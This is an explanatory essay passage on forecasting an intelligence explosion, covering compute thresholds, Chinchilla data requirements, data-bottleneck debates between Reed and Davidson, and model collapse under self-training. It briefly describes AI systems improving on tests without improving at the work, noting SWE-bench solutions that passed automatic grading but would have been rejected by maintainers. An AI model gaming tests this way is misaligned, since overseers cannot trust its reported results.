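Here software means algorithmic efficiency. All three factors grow faster as AI takes over more tasks. If AI does half the work in a research field, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the output. Output rises further if there are many more AI workers than people, but the half that still needs people limits the increase. In Davidson's formula, automating a fraction x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks multiplies it by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters by 4 to 64.

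Under Davidson's best guesses, going from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them takes about 12 years without help from AI and about 5 years with it. When he ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs, the median time was about 3 years, partly because in some simulations AI research was easier to automate than other work. The median date for full automation was 2043.

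Davidson's model has no threshold at which a feedback loop suddenly starts. AI contributes a little to research at first and then more, so progress accelerates throughout the transition. If full automation still requires 10^36 FLOP, lowering the training compute at which AI starts to help makes the transition slower but brings full automation sooner, because weaker systems can contribute earlier. Davidson gave about a 6 per cent chance to a sudden jump in ability around the human level, which his equations cannot represent.

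### An upper bound from imitation

Cotra and Davidson both had to guess how a brain compares with an artificial network. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to avoid this in 2023 with what they called the "direct approach". It uses scaling laws, formulas fitted to experiments that relate a language model's prediction errors to its size and the amount of data in its training. The argument has four steps:

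1. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token. A scaling law estimates how far these probabilities are from those of human text.
2. The smaller the difference, the more text a judge has to read to tell whether a person or the model wrote it.
3. If judges cannot tell the difference over something as long as a scientific paper, the model can do the work of writing one as competently as a person.
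4. So the compute it takes to reach that point is enough for human-level scientific work.

As a rough calculation, suppose that each token of the model's text raises a perfect judge's odds that a machine wrote it by 1 per cent on average. After about 220 tokens the odds have risen ninefold, so a judge who began undecided is 90 per cent sure. If each token raises the odds by only 0.1 per cent, this takes 2,200 tokens, or a few pages. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, implies that a model needs roughly 6 × 10^32 FLOP of training to reduce the average rise to 1 per cent per token and 2 × 10^39 to reduce it to 0.1 per cent. Keeping the judge less than 90 per cent sure over a text ten times as long therefore takes about three million times as much training compute.

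Barnett and Besiroglu reduced the compute requirement because human judges are much less perceptive than a perfect judge. When Barnett first proposed the method, his central estimate was between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP, and he put a reasonable hard upper bound at about 10^40 FLOP with 2022 methods.

The result is an upper bound because imitating researchers is harder than matching their ability. A model could be an excellent researcher and still have a recognisable style. But step 3 is doubtful because someone who reads a paper without repeating the experiments may be unable to tell real results from invented ones. A model could therefore pass the test without being able to make discoveries. The calculation also extrapolates the scaling law far beyond the training runs used to fit it. Epoch AI says its forecast may illustrate what well-informed extrapolation would predict. According to AI Futures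 Project, Epoch's later model GATE went back to Cotra's method for estimating the training requirement.

### What happens at the human level

Cotra's threshold marks faster economic growth, Davidson's marks competence at all cognitive tasks, and Epoch's marks convincing imitation. None of these is by definition an intelligence explosion. Inferring an explosion from human-level work requires a further premise about what AI researchers would achieve once they existed.

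Davidson expected AGI to increase the labour available for software research more than tenfold, so that the first doubling of software efficiency after AGI might take a month or less. He thought it more likely than not that progress in software alone would then keep speeding up. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the chance of this at about 50 per cent, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. It also notes that research could speed up when AI takes it over and then slow down again, if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Reaching a certain level of training compute could therefore produce a large one-time speed-up without causing progress to keep accelerating.

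The size of the speed-up also depends on the training requirement, because a smaller training run may leave fewer chips to run AGIs afterwards. A four-month run of 10^36 effective FLOP needs about 10^29 FLOP/s. Davidson assumed that one AGI runs on 10^16 FLOP/s, so the same chips could then run ten trillion AGIs. If training needed only 10^28 FLOP, the chips for a four-month run could run about 100,000. Davidson warned that with a requirement below 10^28, there might be too few AGIs to speed up research much.

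### The forecast that went wrong

Later critics found that the largest error was in forecasting how fast methods would improve. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's 2025 comparison with Epoch's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but by Epoch's figures it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and prices were fairly close, but they expected methods to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch estimates 3 times. Crox also updated Davidson's model, starting from a prediction of full automation around 2040. When he changed only the inputs covered by Epoch's figures, the date moved to late 2034. When he also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already do a few per cent of AI research tasks, it moved to about 2030.

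Cotra had warned that this was the part of her forecast she had thought about least. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that in 2019, researchers could match the 2012 performance of the image classifier AlexNet with about 44 times less training compute, an improvement of 1.7 times a year. Cotra also used an older survey of six fields by Katja Grace, which her adviser Paul Christiano thought was consistent with 1.3 to 1.9 times a year. She chose a figure near the bottom of this range because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow benchmark more easily than to the whole of human work.

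This caution was sensible, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suggests that the benchmark misled in the opposite direction. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found the simplest efficiency gains, while more gains remained at the frontier. Measured rates of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, so even a perfect measurement on one task may not predict the rate on another. The rate may also depend on scale, since some improvements help large models much more than small ones.

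It is also hard to decide what counts as a better method. A model can often do better if it generates many answers and picks the best. Davidson cited an OpenAI result in which choosing among 100 solutions to a mathematics problem helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thought extra computation of this kind might reduce the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, or possibly more. Estimates of the rate of progress in methods will be higher if they include these gains than if they count only reductions in training compute.

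*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* mentions that Cotra had moved her median forward to 2040 by 2022. The most ridiculed anchors hardly affected the forecast. The very high and very low ones roughly cancel out, and keeping only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same result. If effective compute grows tenfold annually, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the forecast by only one year, but an error in the growth rate compounds every year.

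### One requirement at three rates of progress

Suppose that Davidson's figure of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods is exactly right. Outside estimates put the largest known training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 5,000 times AlphaStar's. If efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, it rose by a factor of 3^5, or 243, which gives the 2025 run an effective compute of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. This is about 8 million times too small. If physical compute then grows fivefold a year and efficiency keeps tripling, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches 10^36 FLOP in log(8 million)/log(15), or about 5.9, years.

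The same calculation with Davidson's original assumption, a doubling every 2.5 years, and with a sixfold yearly gain, twice Epoch's estimate, gives:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective FLOP of the 2025 run | Years from 2025 to reach 10^36 | Physical FLOP of the run that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 | 2 × 10^27 | 10.6 | 10^34 |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 5.9 | 6 × 10^30 |
| 6 | 3.9 × 10^30 | 3.7 | 2 × 10^29 |

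The growth rate of physical compute matters less. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Crox's comparison, the middle case takes about 6.7 years instead of 5.9.

The last column helps show whether the run is feasible. Some training steps must happen one after another, and signals take time to pass through a large model and between chips. In its study of whether scaling can continue to 2030, Epoch AI estimates that these delays would limit a training run on modern hardware to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. With slow progress in methods, the necessary run is at least a hundred times too large for such hardware. With threefold progress it falls within the range of the limit, and with sixfold progress it is well below it. Nobody could perform 10^36 physical FLOP in one run on this hardware, so reaching Davidson's threshold would require better methods.

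Lower compute requirements give much earlier dates. If efficiency rose threefold a year, the 2025 run had already passed Cotra's lifetime figure of 10^28, yet no economy began to grow by 30 per cent a year. This counts against the lowest anchor, though she gave it only a 5 per cent weight and a wide spread around the median. The short-horizon figure of 10^31 would be reached about 1.6 years after the 2025 run, or within four months if efficiency rose sixfold a year. When Davidson tried a median requirement of 10^31 and kept his slower rate of software progress, the projected date of full automation moved from 2043 to about 2034.

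If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a requirement of 10^36 FLOP in 2020 falls to 4 × 10^33 FLOP by 2025. Any FLOP threshold, including one in a law, therefore needs a stated year and set of methods. The threshold also depends on having suitable training data, which Davidson left out of his model.

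## How much data there is and how much would be needed

If "information singularity" means that enough data would set off an intelligence explosion, the obvious measure is volume. In September 2026, Western Digital's *The Next AI Challenge* cited a projection by the market research firm IDC that the world would generate 274 zettabytes of data that year (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). Most of this data soon disappears, because the world's installed storage holds only about 13 zettabytes.

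The amount of public text suitable for training language models is far smaller. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates it at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At four bytes a token, 300 trillion tokens take up 1.2 petabytes, or about a ten-millionth of the world's storage capacity. *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (Larini, 2026) puts the data generated worldwide in 2025 at 6.9 petabytes a second. At that rate, the world produced as many bytes as the whole stock of usable text about every sixth of a second.

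Volume is a poor measure because copies and bulky formats inflate it. Larini, who runs IDC, says only a tenth of the data is original. An hour of high-definition video from a doorbell camera, at 5 megabits a second, takes up nine times as much space as Turing's figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as roughly 30 tokens, which would take up 120 bytes as text. At that rate, all the video on the web comes to 1,350 trillion tokens, less than five times the stock of usable text.

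### How Epoch counted the text

Villalobos and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, started from the number of pages in Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At four bytes a token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens, and their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each figure, has a median of 510 trillion. Much web text is too poor to help a model, so they kept only 10 to 40 per cent of the total. They then multiplied the remainder by three to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting it three times, for example, gives about 300 trillion.

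Both adjustments depend on training methods. In 2022 Epoch AI had estimated that there were only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that developers would use it all by 2024. It attributes the thirtyfold increase in its estimate two years later to other researchers' findings that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than books and scientific papers, and that training repeatedly on the same text did little harm. The stock of usable text, like a critical mass, therefore has a definite size only under stated conditions, which here include the training methods.

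### What the Chinchilla rule requires

The usual way to calculate how much text a training run needs comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results to a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. This A is not the A that stands for capability in the growth equation.

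Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the training compute is C = 6 × N × D. For a fixed C, doubling the size of the model means halving the text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the calculation of the best balance. The error is lowest when shifting a little compute from parameters to tokens, or back, makes no difference, which happens when

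α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The experiments found α and β to be about equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N, is (B/A)^(1/α) at any compute budget. With α at 0.35 and B at 2.85 times A, the ratio is 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters and was trained on a quarter of the text, using the same compute. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

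Substituting N = D/20 into the formula for compute gives

C = 0.3 × D²

A training run with a hundred times as much compute therefore needs ten times as much text. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known run of 2025, needs about 41 trillion tokens. The stock of 300 trillion tokens is enough for a run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 54 times as large. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, training runs will reach this size about two and a half years later, around the start of 2028. Villalobos and colleagues also give 2028 as their median date for using up the stock, with most of the probability between 2026 and 2032.

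The rule also makes it possible to add the missing data to Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods. The previous section calculated the physical size of the run that would meet it under three rates of progress. The text needed would be:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Physical FLOP | Tokens needed | Multiple of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 | 10^34 | 180,000 trillion | 600 |
| 3 | 6 × 10^30 | 4,500 trillion | 15 |
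| 6 | 2 × 10^29 | 820 trillion | 3 |

On these figures, developers run out of public text before they reach the requirement, even with fast progress in methods. But the rule only gives the way to reach a given error with the least compute. A developer with too little text can also train a larger model on the text available. As N grows, the term A/N^α shrinks towards zero, while B/D^β stays the same. If α equals β, the two terms are equal at the best balance, so enlarging the model from there can at most halve the avoidable error. A balanced run would need about 7 times the text and 50 times the compute to reach the same error. Epoch AI calculates a gain equivalent to about 100 times the compute, after which making the model larger barely reduces the error.

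### Why the rule is less useful now

The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a given training budget but does not count the cost of running it afterwards. Developers with many customers prefer smaller models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they train them on far more text than the rule prescribes. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, used about ten times as many tokens per parameter as the rule prescribes. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that under the Chinchilla rule the stock of text would run out at 5 × 10^28 FLOP, allowing for slight growth in the stock by then. If developers used five times the Chinchilla ratio, it would run out at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

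Higher-quality text lowers the requirement. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original result, mentions a finding that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality data. The formula is also unreliable far outside the range of the experiments it is based on. An estimate based on Chinchilla scaling implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman, a researcher at the organisation, explains why he doubts this estimate.

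Developers can get more text from social media platforms and messaging apps, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate each hold about a quadrillion tokens. But using private messages would violate people's privacy, and competing companies control them. Developers can also pay people to write, but this is slow. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

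AI systems can write much more cheaply. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Such text, called synthetic data, works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) points out that nobody can reliably verify the quality of synthetic data in open-ended subjects, and that it is less varied than human writing. Training repeatedly on unfiltered output can also make models worse.

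Reinforcement learning departs further from the rule. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The model produces the text itself, so the amount of text people have written is no longer the limit. Developers instead need "environments", each consisting of a task, the tools to attempt it and a way of scoring the result. One environment can yield any number of tokens, so the token count is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it.

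The amount of data needed also depends on sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example. In a footnote to a 2026 article, Forethought says that current language models learn from about 100,000 to 1 million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. Dividing 41 trillion tokens by those numbers gives 41 million to 410 million, so a system that learned as efficiently as a person would already have hundreds of thousands of times more text than it needed. Human-level ability therefore doesn't require a fixed number of tokens, because a better learning method could lower the requirement from more than the whole web to less than a gigabyte.

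### Practice that nobody has recorded

A large stock of text may still be the wrong kind of data. This is the main argument of Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that automating AI research would not quickly lead to superintelligence in every field, for the following reasons:

1. Becoming good at nearly any task takes practice.
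2. For most tasks, AI companies do not have the data that such practice would require.
3. Greater sample efficiency would not help, because in most cases the relevant data does not exist at all.
4. Simulations and synthetic data cannot replace it.
5. So AI systems would have to work throughout the economy to get the data.

The first two steps depend on the difference between descriptions of a task and records of someone doing it. For programming the two are nearly the same, since a program is text and the internet has vast numbers of them. For most other work the internet has commentary and advice. Reed compares training a model on this material to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of games. He says Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes fluently about strategy in the card game *Dominion* but plays it poorly.

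Reed's third step is that multiplying a learner's efficiency by a thousand doesn't help if it has no relevant examples to learn from. This is true, but the argument depends on there being no relevant examples. Nobody has a complete record of how to negotiate a ceasefire, but human negotiators learn something from memoirs, transcripts and histories. Improving sample efficiency may include finding ways to learn more from such indirect evidence. Reed could reply that people who read memoirs have also spent their lives dealing with other people.

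The fourth step gives the essay its title. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. An isolated AI system could judge its progress only by tests that it or its developers had written, so it might improve on the tests without improving at the work. Reed cites SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that passed automatic grading. If tests mislead this much in programming, they could mislead even more in running a restaurant or winning an election.

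Reed also makes a more speculative claim, which he attributes to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some data comes into existence only when people act. No simulation can contain customers' reactions to a new product, because the customers have not formed them yet. This would limit any system, however intelligent, though people also start successful companies without knowing how customers will react. An AI system might need less trial and error than its competitors, even if it could not avoid it entirely.

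The essay does not rule out an explosion confined to AI research. Reed accepts that programming is an exception and that AI companies benefit from being their own customers. An AI system in a data centre can train a new model and see whether it works. In July 2026, however, he made the broader argument to the online publication Transformer that AI research itself depends on skills for which there is little data, such as choosing promising experiments, coordinating many lines of research, running huge computing clusters and producing chips (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*).

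Reed's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. If every employee wore a camera, narrated the job and answered an AI system's questions, he suspects that developers would still need months of recordings to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that they would need more time to learn to use the new kind of data. These delays could add several years. The example is evidence about a slower loop that includes hardware, because chip production is not part of a software intelligence explosion.

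Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, described a shortage in digital work too. To make environments that teach models to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages, he needs experts in such attacks, and there are few of them. He told Transformer that anyone who tries to expand this work too fast will "just produce slop". He has a commercial reason to say that good environments are hard to build, but the companies that pay for them seem to agree.

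### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, whose model of training compute appeared in the previous section, answered these arguments in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026). He distinguishes shortages of quantity (more of the data a developer already has), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (data on skills that are missing altogether).

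Davidson concedes that shortages of data, in both quantity and quality, already reduce the gains from larger training runs. There is plenty of code but little data that shows good judgement about research, and if reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, developers may have to build environments for most parts of the job. He thinks this could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Data could therefore determine when that automation happens, even if it has no effect on what happens afterwards.

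His main claims are about what happens after "AI-human parity", the point at which a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He then considers each kind of shortage.

Davidson does not expect the quantity of data to matter. Better software gets the same ability from less compute and less data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. A software explosion also could not use ever more data, because training on more data takes more compute and the stock of chips stays fixed.

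**Quality.** Davidson accepts that much of what researchers measure as progress in algorithms may come from better data. Developers have improved their data by filtering the web and paying experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as examples. These methods work up to what he calls the "human-quality ceiling", the quality of the best data that people or their existing products can readily supply. To go beyond it, AI systems would have to create better examples than any they have seen. They could spend a long time thinking about a problem and then train a successor to reach the same answer quickly. They could also set problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

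AI systems at parity would probably still learn less efficiently than people, but they would make up for it with their numbers, their speed and the immense amount people have written about current methods. A model's knowledge of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, comes mostly from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, and only in small part from the paper that introduced it. When AI systems invent a replacement, no such material will exist for it. Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". AI systems could recover the lost ability by writing the missing tutorials and practice problems themselves, or by finding more efficient ways to learn, but either would take time and compute.

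Davidson expects both the human-quality ceiling and the paradigm tax to slow an explosion but not to stop it from accelerating. For example, AI might otherwise take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 month from there to superintelligence. If both steps took 50 per cent longer, they would last 6 months and 1.5 months, and the second would still be four times as fast as the first. He would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the total time.

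### Does the handicap stay the same?

The arithmetic is correct if the handicap is constant. In the growth equation dA/dt = k × A^p, making every step take 50 per cent longer divides k by 1.5 but does not change the growth exponent p. The threshold on the rate is at p = 1, so a constant handicap cannot move a process across it. But if the handicap grows in proportion to A^q, the exponent falls to p − q. With q = 0.3, an exponent of 1.2 falls to 0.9, and growth that would have reached infinity in a finite time no longer does.

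Here is the same point in months, for a process in which each step would normally take 80 per cent as long as the one before:

| Step | No handicap | Constant 50% handicap | Handicap that grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 6.7 |

In the last column, the handicap multiplies the length of the first step by 1.5, and this multiplier rises by 30 per cent at each step, which is enough to turn acceleration into a gradual slowdown. In Davidson's example, where the second step is four times as fast as the first, the multiplier would have to rise more than fourfold to cause a slowdown. His conclusion therefore holds if software progress would otherwise accelerate strongly, but could fail if it would only just accelerate. He and two co-authors had put the chance of any acceleration at about 50 per cent, so the weaker case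 deserves attention.

He supports a constant handicap with an argument from symmetry. Above the human-quality ceiling, AI systems have no human examples for either step, so in Forethought's footnote he concludes that their absence does not affect the second step more. This shows that both steps lack the same source of help, but not that the help would have been worth the same at both, or that the substitute takes the same effort. If AI systems make better examples by thinking for longer, each improvement may need more thinking than the last, and checking more advanced work may also take longer. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* says that every further task is already becoming more expensive to solve, although this is about scaling in general, not data above the human level.

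The paradigm tax is likely to grow at first. The first new technique that AI systems invent may be a variation on the transformer, and most human writing about transformers will still help them understand it. A later technique may have almost nothing in common with current methods. The tax rises as human writing becomes less relevant, and stops rising for this reason once that writing is useless. It could also fall, because Davidson expects AI systems to learn so well that they can master an idea from a short description. A temporary rise would matter most when progress has only begun to speed up.

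The quality handicap could also work in the opposite direction. The same footnote describes another model, in which good data becomes steadily harder to find as developers approach the human ceiling. Past trends in software progress would then already include a small slowdown every year. Once AI systems passed the ceiling, this slowdown would stop getting worse, and progress would accelerate more than the trends suggest. Davidson prefers the model with a single drop at the ceiling, because extracting existing data seems to him quite different from making it from scratch. He also notes that data in many areas has been approaching the ceiling, apparently without a slowdown, which suggests the effect is small.

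None of this settles whether the handicap is constant. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes measuring how much of the gain in software comes from data. For instance, researchers could train one model with an old algorithm on new data and another with a new algorithm on old data, then compare both with the original. If better data accounts for most of the gain, forecasts that extrapolate past progress depend heavily on finding a replacement for human experts.

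### From digital tasks to physical work

Davidson's account of how AI could reach most of the economy relies on AI systems discovering a much more efficient way of learning while they are still in the data centre. He grants that a trained network generalises badly, so a network that has learned chess cannot play Go. But a learning method can work in many domains. AlphaZero, the method that produced the chess network, can also produce a Go network. The transformer was designed to process language but also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna and can also handle abstract mathematics.

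These examples show that a learning method can work in a new field, but Davidson's argument also requires its sample efficiency to carry over. AlphaZero learned both games by playing millions of simulated games against itself, which is possible because their rules are exact and a computer can play them quickly. Transformers also needed large amounts of new data for images and sound. Human learning is a better example, because people learn new skills from little data. But it evolved in the physical world and spread to abstract tasks, while his AI systems would have to start with abstract tasks and extend their learning to physical ones.

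Reed objects that nobody can tell which learning method is best without testing on varied, real problems. Davidson answers that researchers could develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and a few physical ones, and revise it until it transfers. A method developed on mathematics and programming might go on to the computer game *World of Warcraft* and then to obscure accounting software. This seems sensible, and evolution involved no such deliberate effort. But a program can usually restart digital tasks, run them faster than real time and record everything that happens, which isn't possible with physical tasks. A method could exploit these features on every digital test and then fail in a hospital or on a building site, so the few physical tests matter most.

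Even an efficient learner needs some examples of each job. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. At 40 hours a week and 30 tokens per second of video, the recordings would come to about 75 billion tokens. That is 1/4,000 of the stock of public text, so quantity is not the obstacle. According to Transformer, however, such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods. Davidson's solution depends on better methods being developed first.

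Companies may also refuse to make the recordings, since their employees' knowledge is often what keeps competitors away. Davidson thinks AI developers could offer a very high price, or train a separate system that only the company may use. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of a software explosion. He acknowledges that employees might resist, and that skills specific to one position would take longer to learn, because an AI system would have to follow the one person who has them.

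Three hundred years of experience gathered in four months also differs from one person's decades in a job. The recordings would show many ordinary days and many ways of handling the same problem, which may be enough for learning a surgeon's technique or an electrician's repairs. But no recording would follow a decision for longer than four months, so an AI system could not learn from them whether a new factory makes money or a building lasts.

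## Whether a system can gain information from itself

If AI systems run out of useful human data, they will have to learn from material they produce themselves. One objection is that this cannot work in principle, because a closed system cannot create information. *Complexity and Intelligence* classes this objection among the challenges to self-improving minds inspired by the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved limits on what formal systems can prove. If the objection is right, no amount of computing power could start an intelligence explosion without a steady supply of new data from outside. The objection rests on two correct mathematical results, but there is dispute over whether what they measure limits a system's ability.

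### Twenty bits in a million generations

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. So do the first million digits of pi, which look random but come from a short calculation. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than a list of the tosses can produce it. Switching to another programming language changes these figures by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

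Suppose that a program f turns x into y. Anyone who has a program for x can get y by running f on the result, so y cannot be much more complex than x and f together. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write this as

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant.

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist known for his work on data compression, applied this idea to self-improvement. On a mailing list about the singularity, Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked for a model of recursive self-improvement in which agents work out for themselves how to become more intelligent. He excluded any advice from outside, and any selection by a test that the agents had not chosen. Under these conditions a program gains at most about log₂ n bits of complexity in n generations:

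1. Let P₁ be the first version, including everything it needs to write and test a successor.
2. P₁ writes P₂, P₂ writes P₃, and so on. Nothing enters from outside, so each version fully determines the next.
3. Anyone who wants to reproduce Pₙ therefore needs only P₁, the number n and a short instruction to stop at the nth version.
4. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits.

Log₂ of a million is 19.9, so a million generations add about 20 bits, less than it takes to store three letters of text. A billion generations add about 30 bits. To gain the billion bits that Thomas Landauer estimated a person remembers, the program would need about 2^1,000,000,000 generations.

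If ability rose in proportion to complexity, there could be no intelligence explosion in a closed system, because each further bit would take twice as many generations as the one before. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, assumes a link of this kind when he calls it an open problem whether a system can deliberately invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". But the link is doubtful, because a program that tosses coins and stores the results gains about one bit of complexity per toss without becoming more capable.

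The conditions are also so strict that hardly anything meets them. Mahoney did not count machine learning, human education or evolution as recursive self-improvement. A kilobyte of outside measurements can contain 8,000 bits, 400 times as much as a million generations of a closed system could add, and AI companies would have no reason to withhold so little data from their systems.

Denis (2008), one of Mahoney's critics on the list, argued in *Re: A model of RSI* that a program "rewriting itself" is an illusion, because a computer makes no real distinction between programs and data. Mahoney agreed that, under the definitions in his draft paper, such a program was no different from an ordinary one whose results improve the longer it runs. This concession matters because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A program that takes a second and one that takes a billion years have the same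 complexity if their code is the same length.

### Training on one's own output

Arguments about language models usually rely on the data processing inequality. This theorem concerns mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Suppose that someone picks one of eight cities at random, two in each of four countries, and tells you only the country. Identifying the city takes 3 bits, and you have received 2. You can translate the message or think about it for a year, but you won't get the third bit from it. In general, if M is a source, X is data from that source, and Y is anything computed from X alone, then

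I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

where I is mutual information.

Hector Zenil of King's College London applied this to models trained on their own writing in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (2026). In his analysis, a share α of each generation's training data comes from the real world, and the previous model generates the rest. He assumed that α falls towards zero as a system becomes autonomous, and argued that two kinds of damage follow.

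The model loses diversity because it can generate only a finite number of samples, N. Something with a 1 in N chance of appearing in each sample has about a 37 per cent chance of never appearing. If the next model copies the samples exactly, it will never produce that thing, and neither will its successors. The model also drifts, because without real data to correct them, small errors add up in a random walk. By the data processing inequality, no generation can contain more information about the world than the one before it.

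Both effects depend heavily on the details. Zenil proved that if α stays constant above zero, a perfect learner eventually matches the real data. If α is 0.1, less than 1 per cent of the original discrepancy remains after 44 generations. A revised version of the paper, written with two co-authors, adds that even at α = 0 an exact copy of a model is neither better nor worse than the original, and that drawing N samples removes 1/N of the diversity in each generation. If diversity means the chance that two random samples differ, it takes about 700 generations to halve when N is 1,000 and about 700,000 when N is a million. Loss from sampling alone would therefore be slow for a developer who generates billions of samples.

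Real models have deteriorated much faster because they also learn imperfectly. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, describes the best-known experiments. The researchers took OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next generation on this output, which was as large as the original dataset, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original articles, the models became steadily worse at predicting real text. By the ninth generation, a model given a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random tenth of the original data in every generation,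 the models became only slightly worse.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), studied what happens if developers add each artificial dataset to the earlier data instead of replacing it. For linear regression, a simple method of fitting a formula to data, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 generations it is 100 times the initial error. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the initial error (the exact bound is π²/6). In their experiments, accumulating data also prevented collapse in language models and in models that generate images or molecules.

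This result shows that a falling share of real data is not enough to cause collapse. If each generation adds a dataset of the same size, real data makes up half of the total in the second generation and 1% in the hundredth. Its share approaches zero, as Zenil assumed, but all the original data is still there. Zenil accepts in the revised version of the paper that retaining or accumulating data prevents collapse. Developers have no reason to delete the human text they already have, so experiments that deleted it don't reliably predict what will happen to developers' models.

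A model can avoid collapse without improving. If it is trained to imitate its own average output, there is no reason to expect it to surpass that average. Improvement requires some way to separate the better outputs from the worse ones.

### What a test adds

Suppose a model solves a type of mathematics problem correctly 1 per cent of the time, and a program can check the answers. If the model makes 100 attempts at each problem, it will find at least one correct answer to about 63 per cent of them. Developers can train a successor on only the correct attempts. The successor may well solve many of these problems on its first attempt, even though nobody supplied the answers.

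The first version of Zenil's paper already made an exception for systems whose standard of truth is part of a formal environment, such as a game or a compiler. The revised version counts self-play in games, proof checkers and program tests as outside criteria. On this view, a proposal must pass a test whose result does not depend on what the model has already learned.

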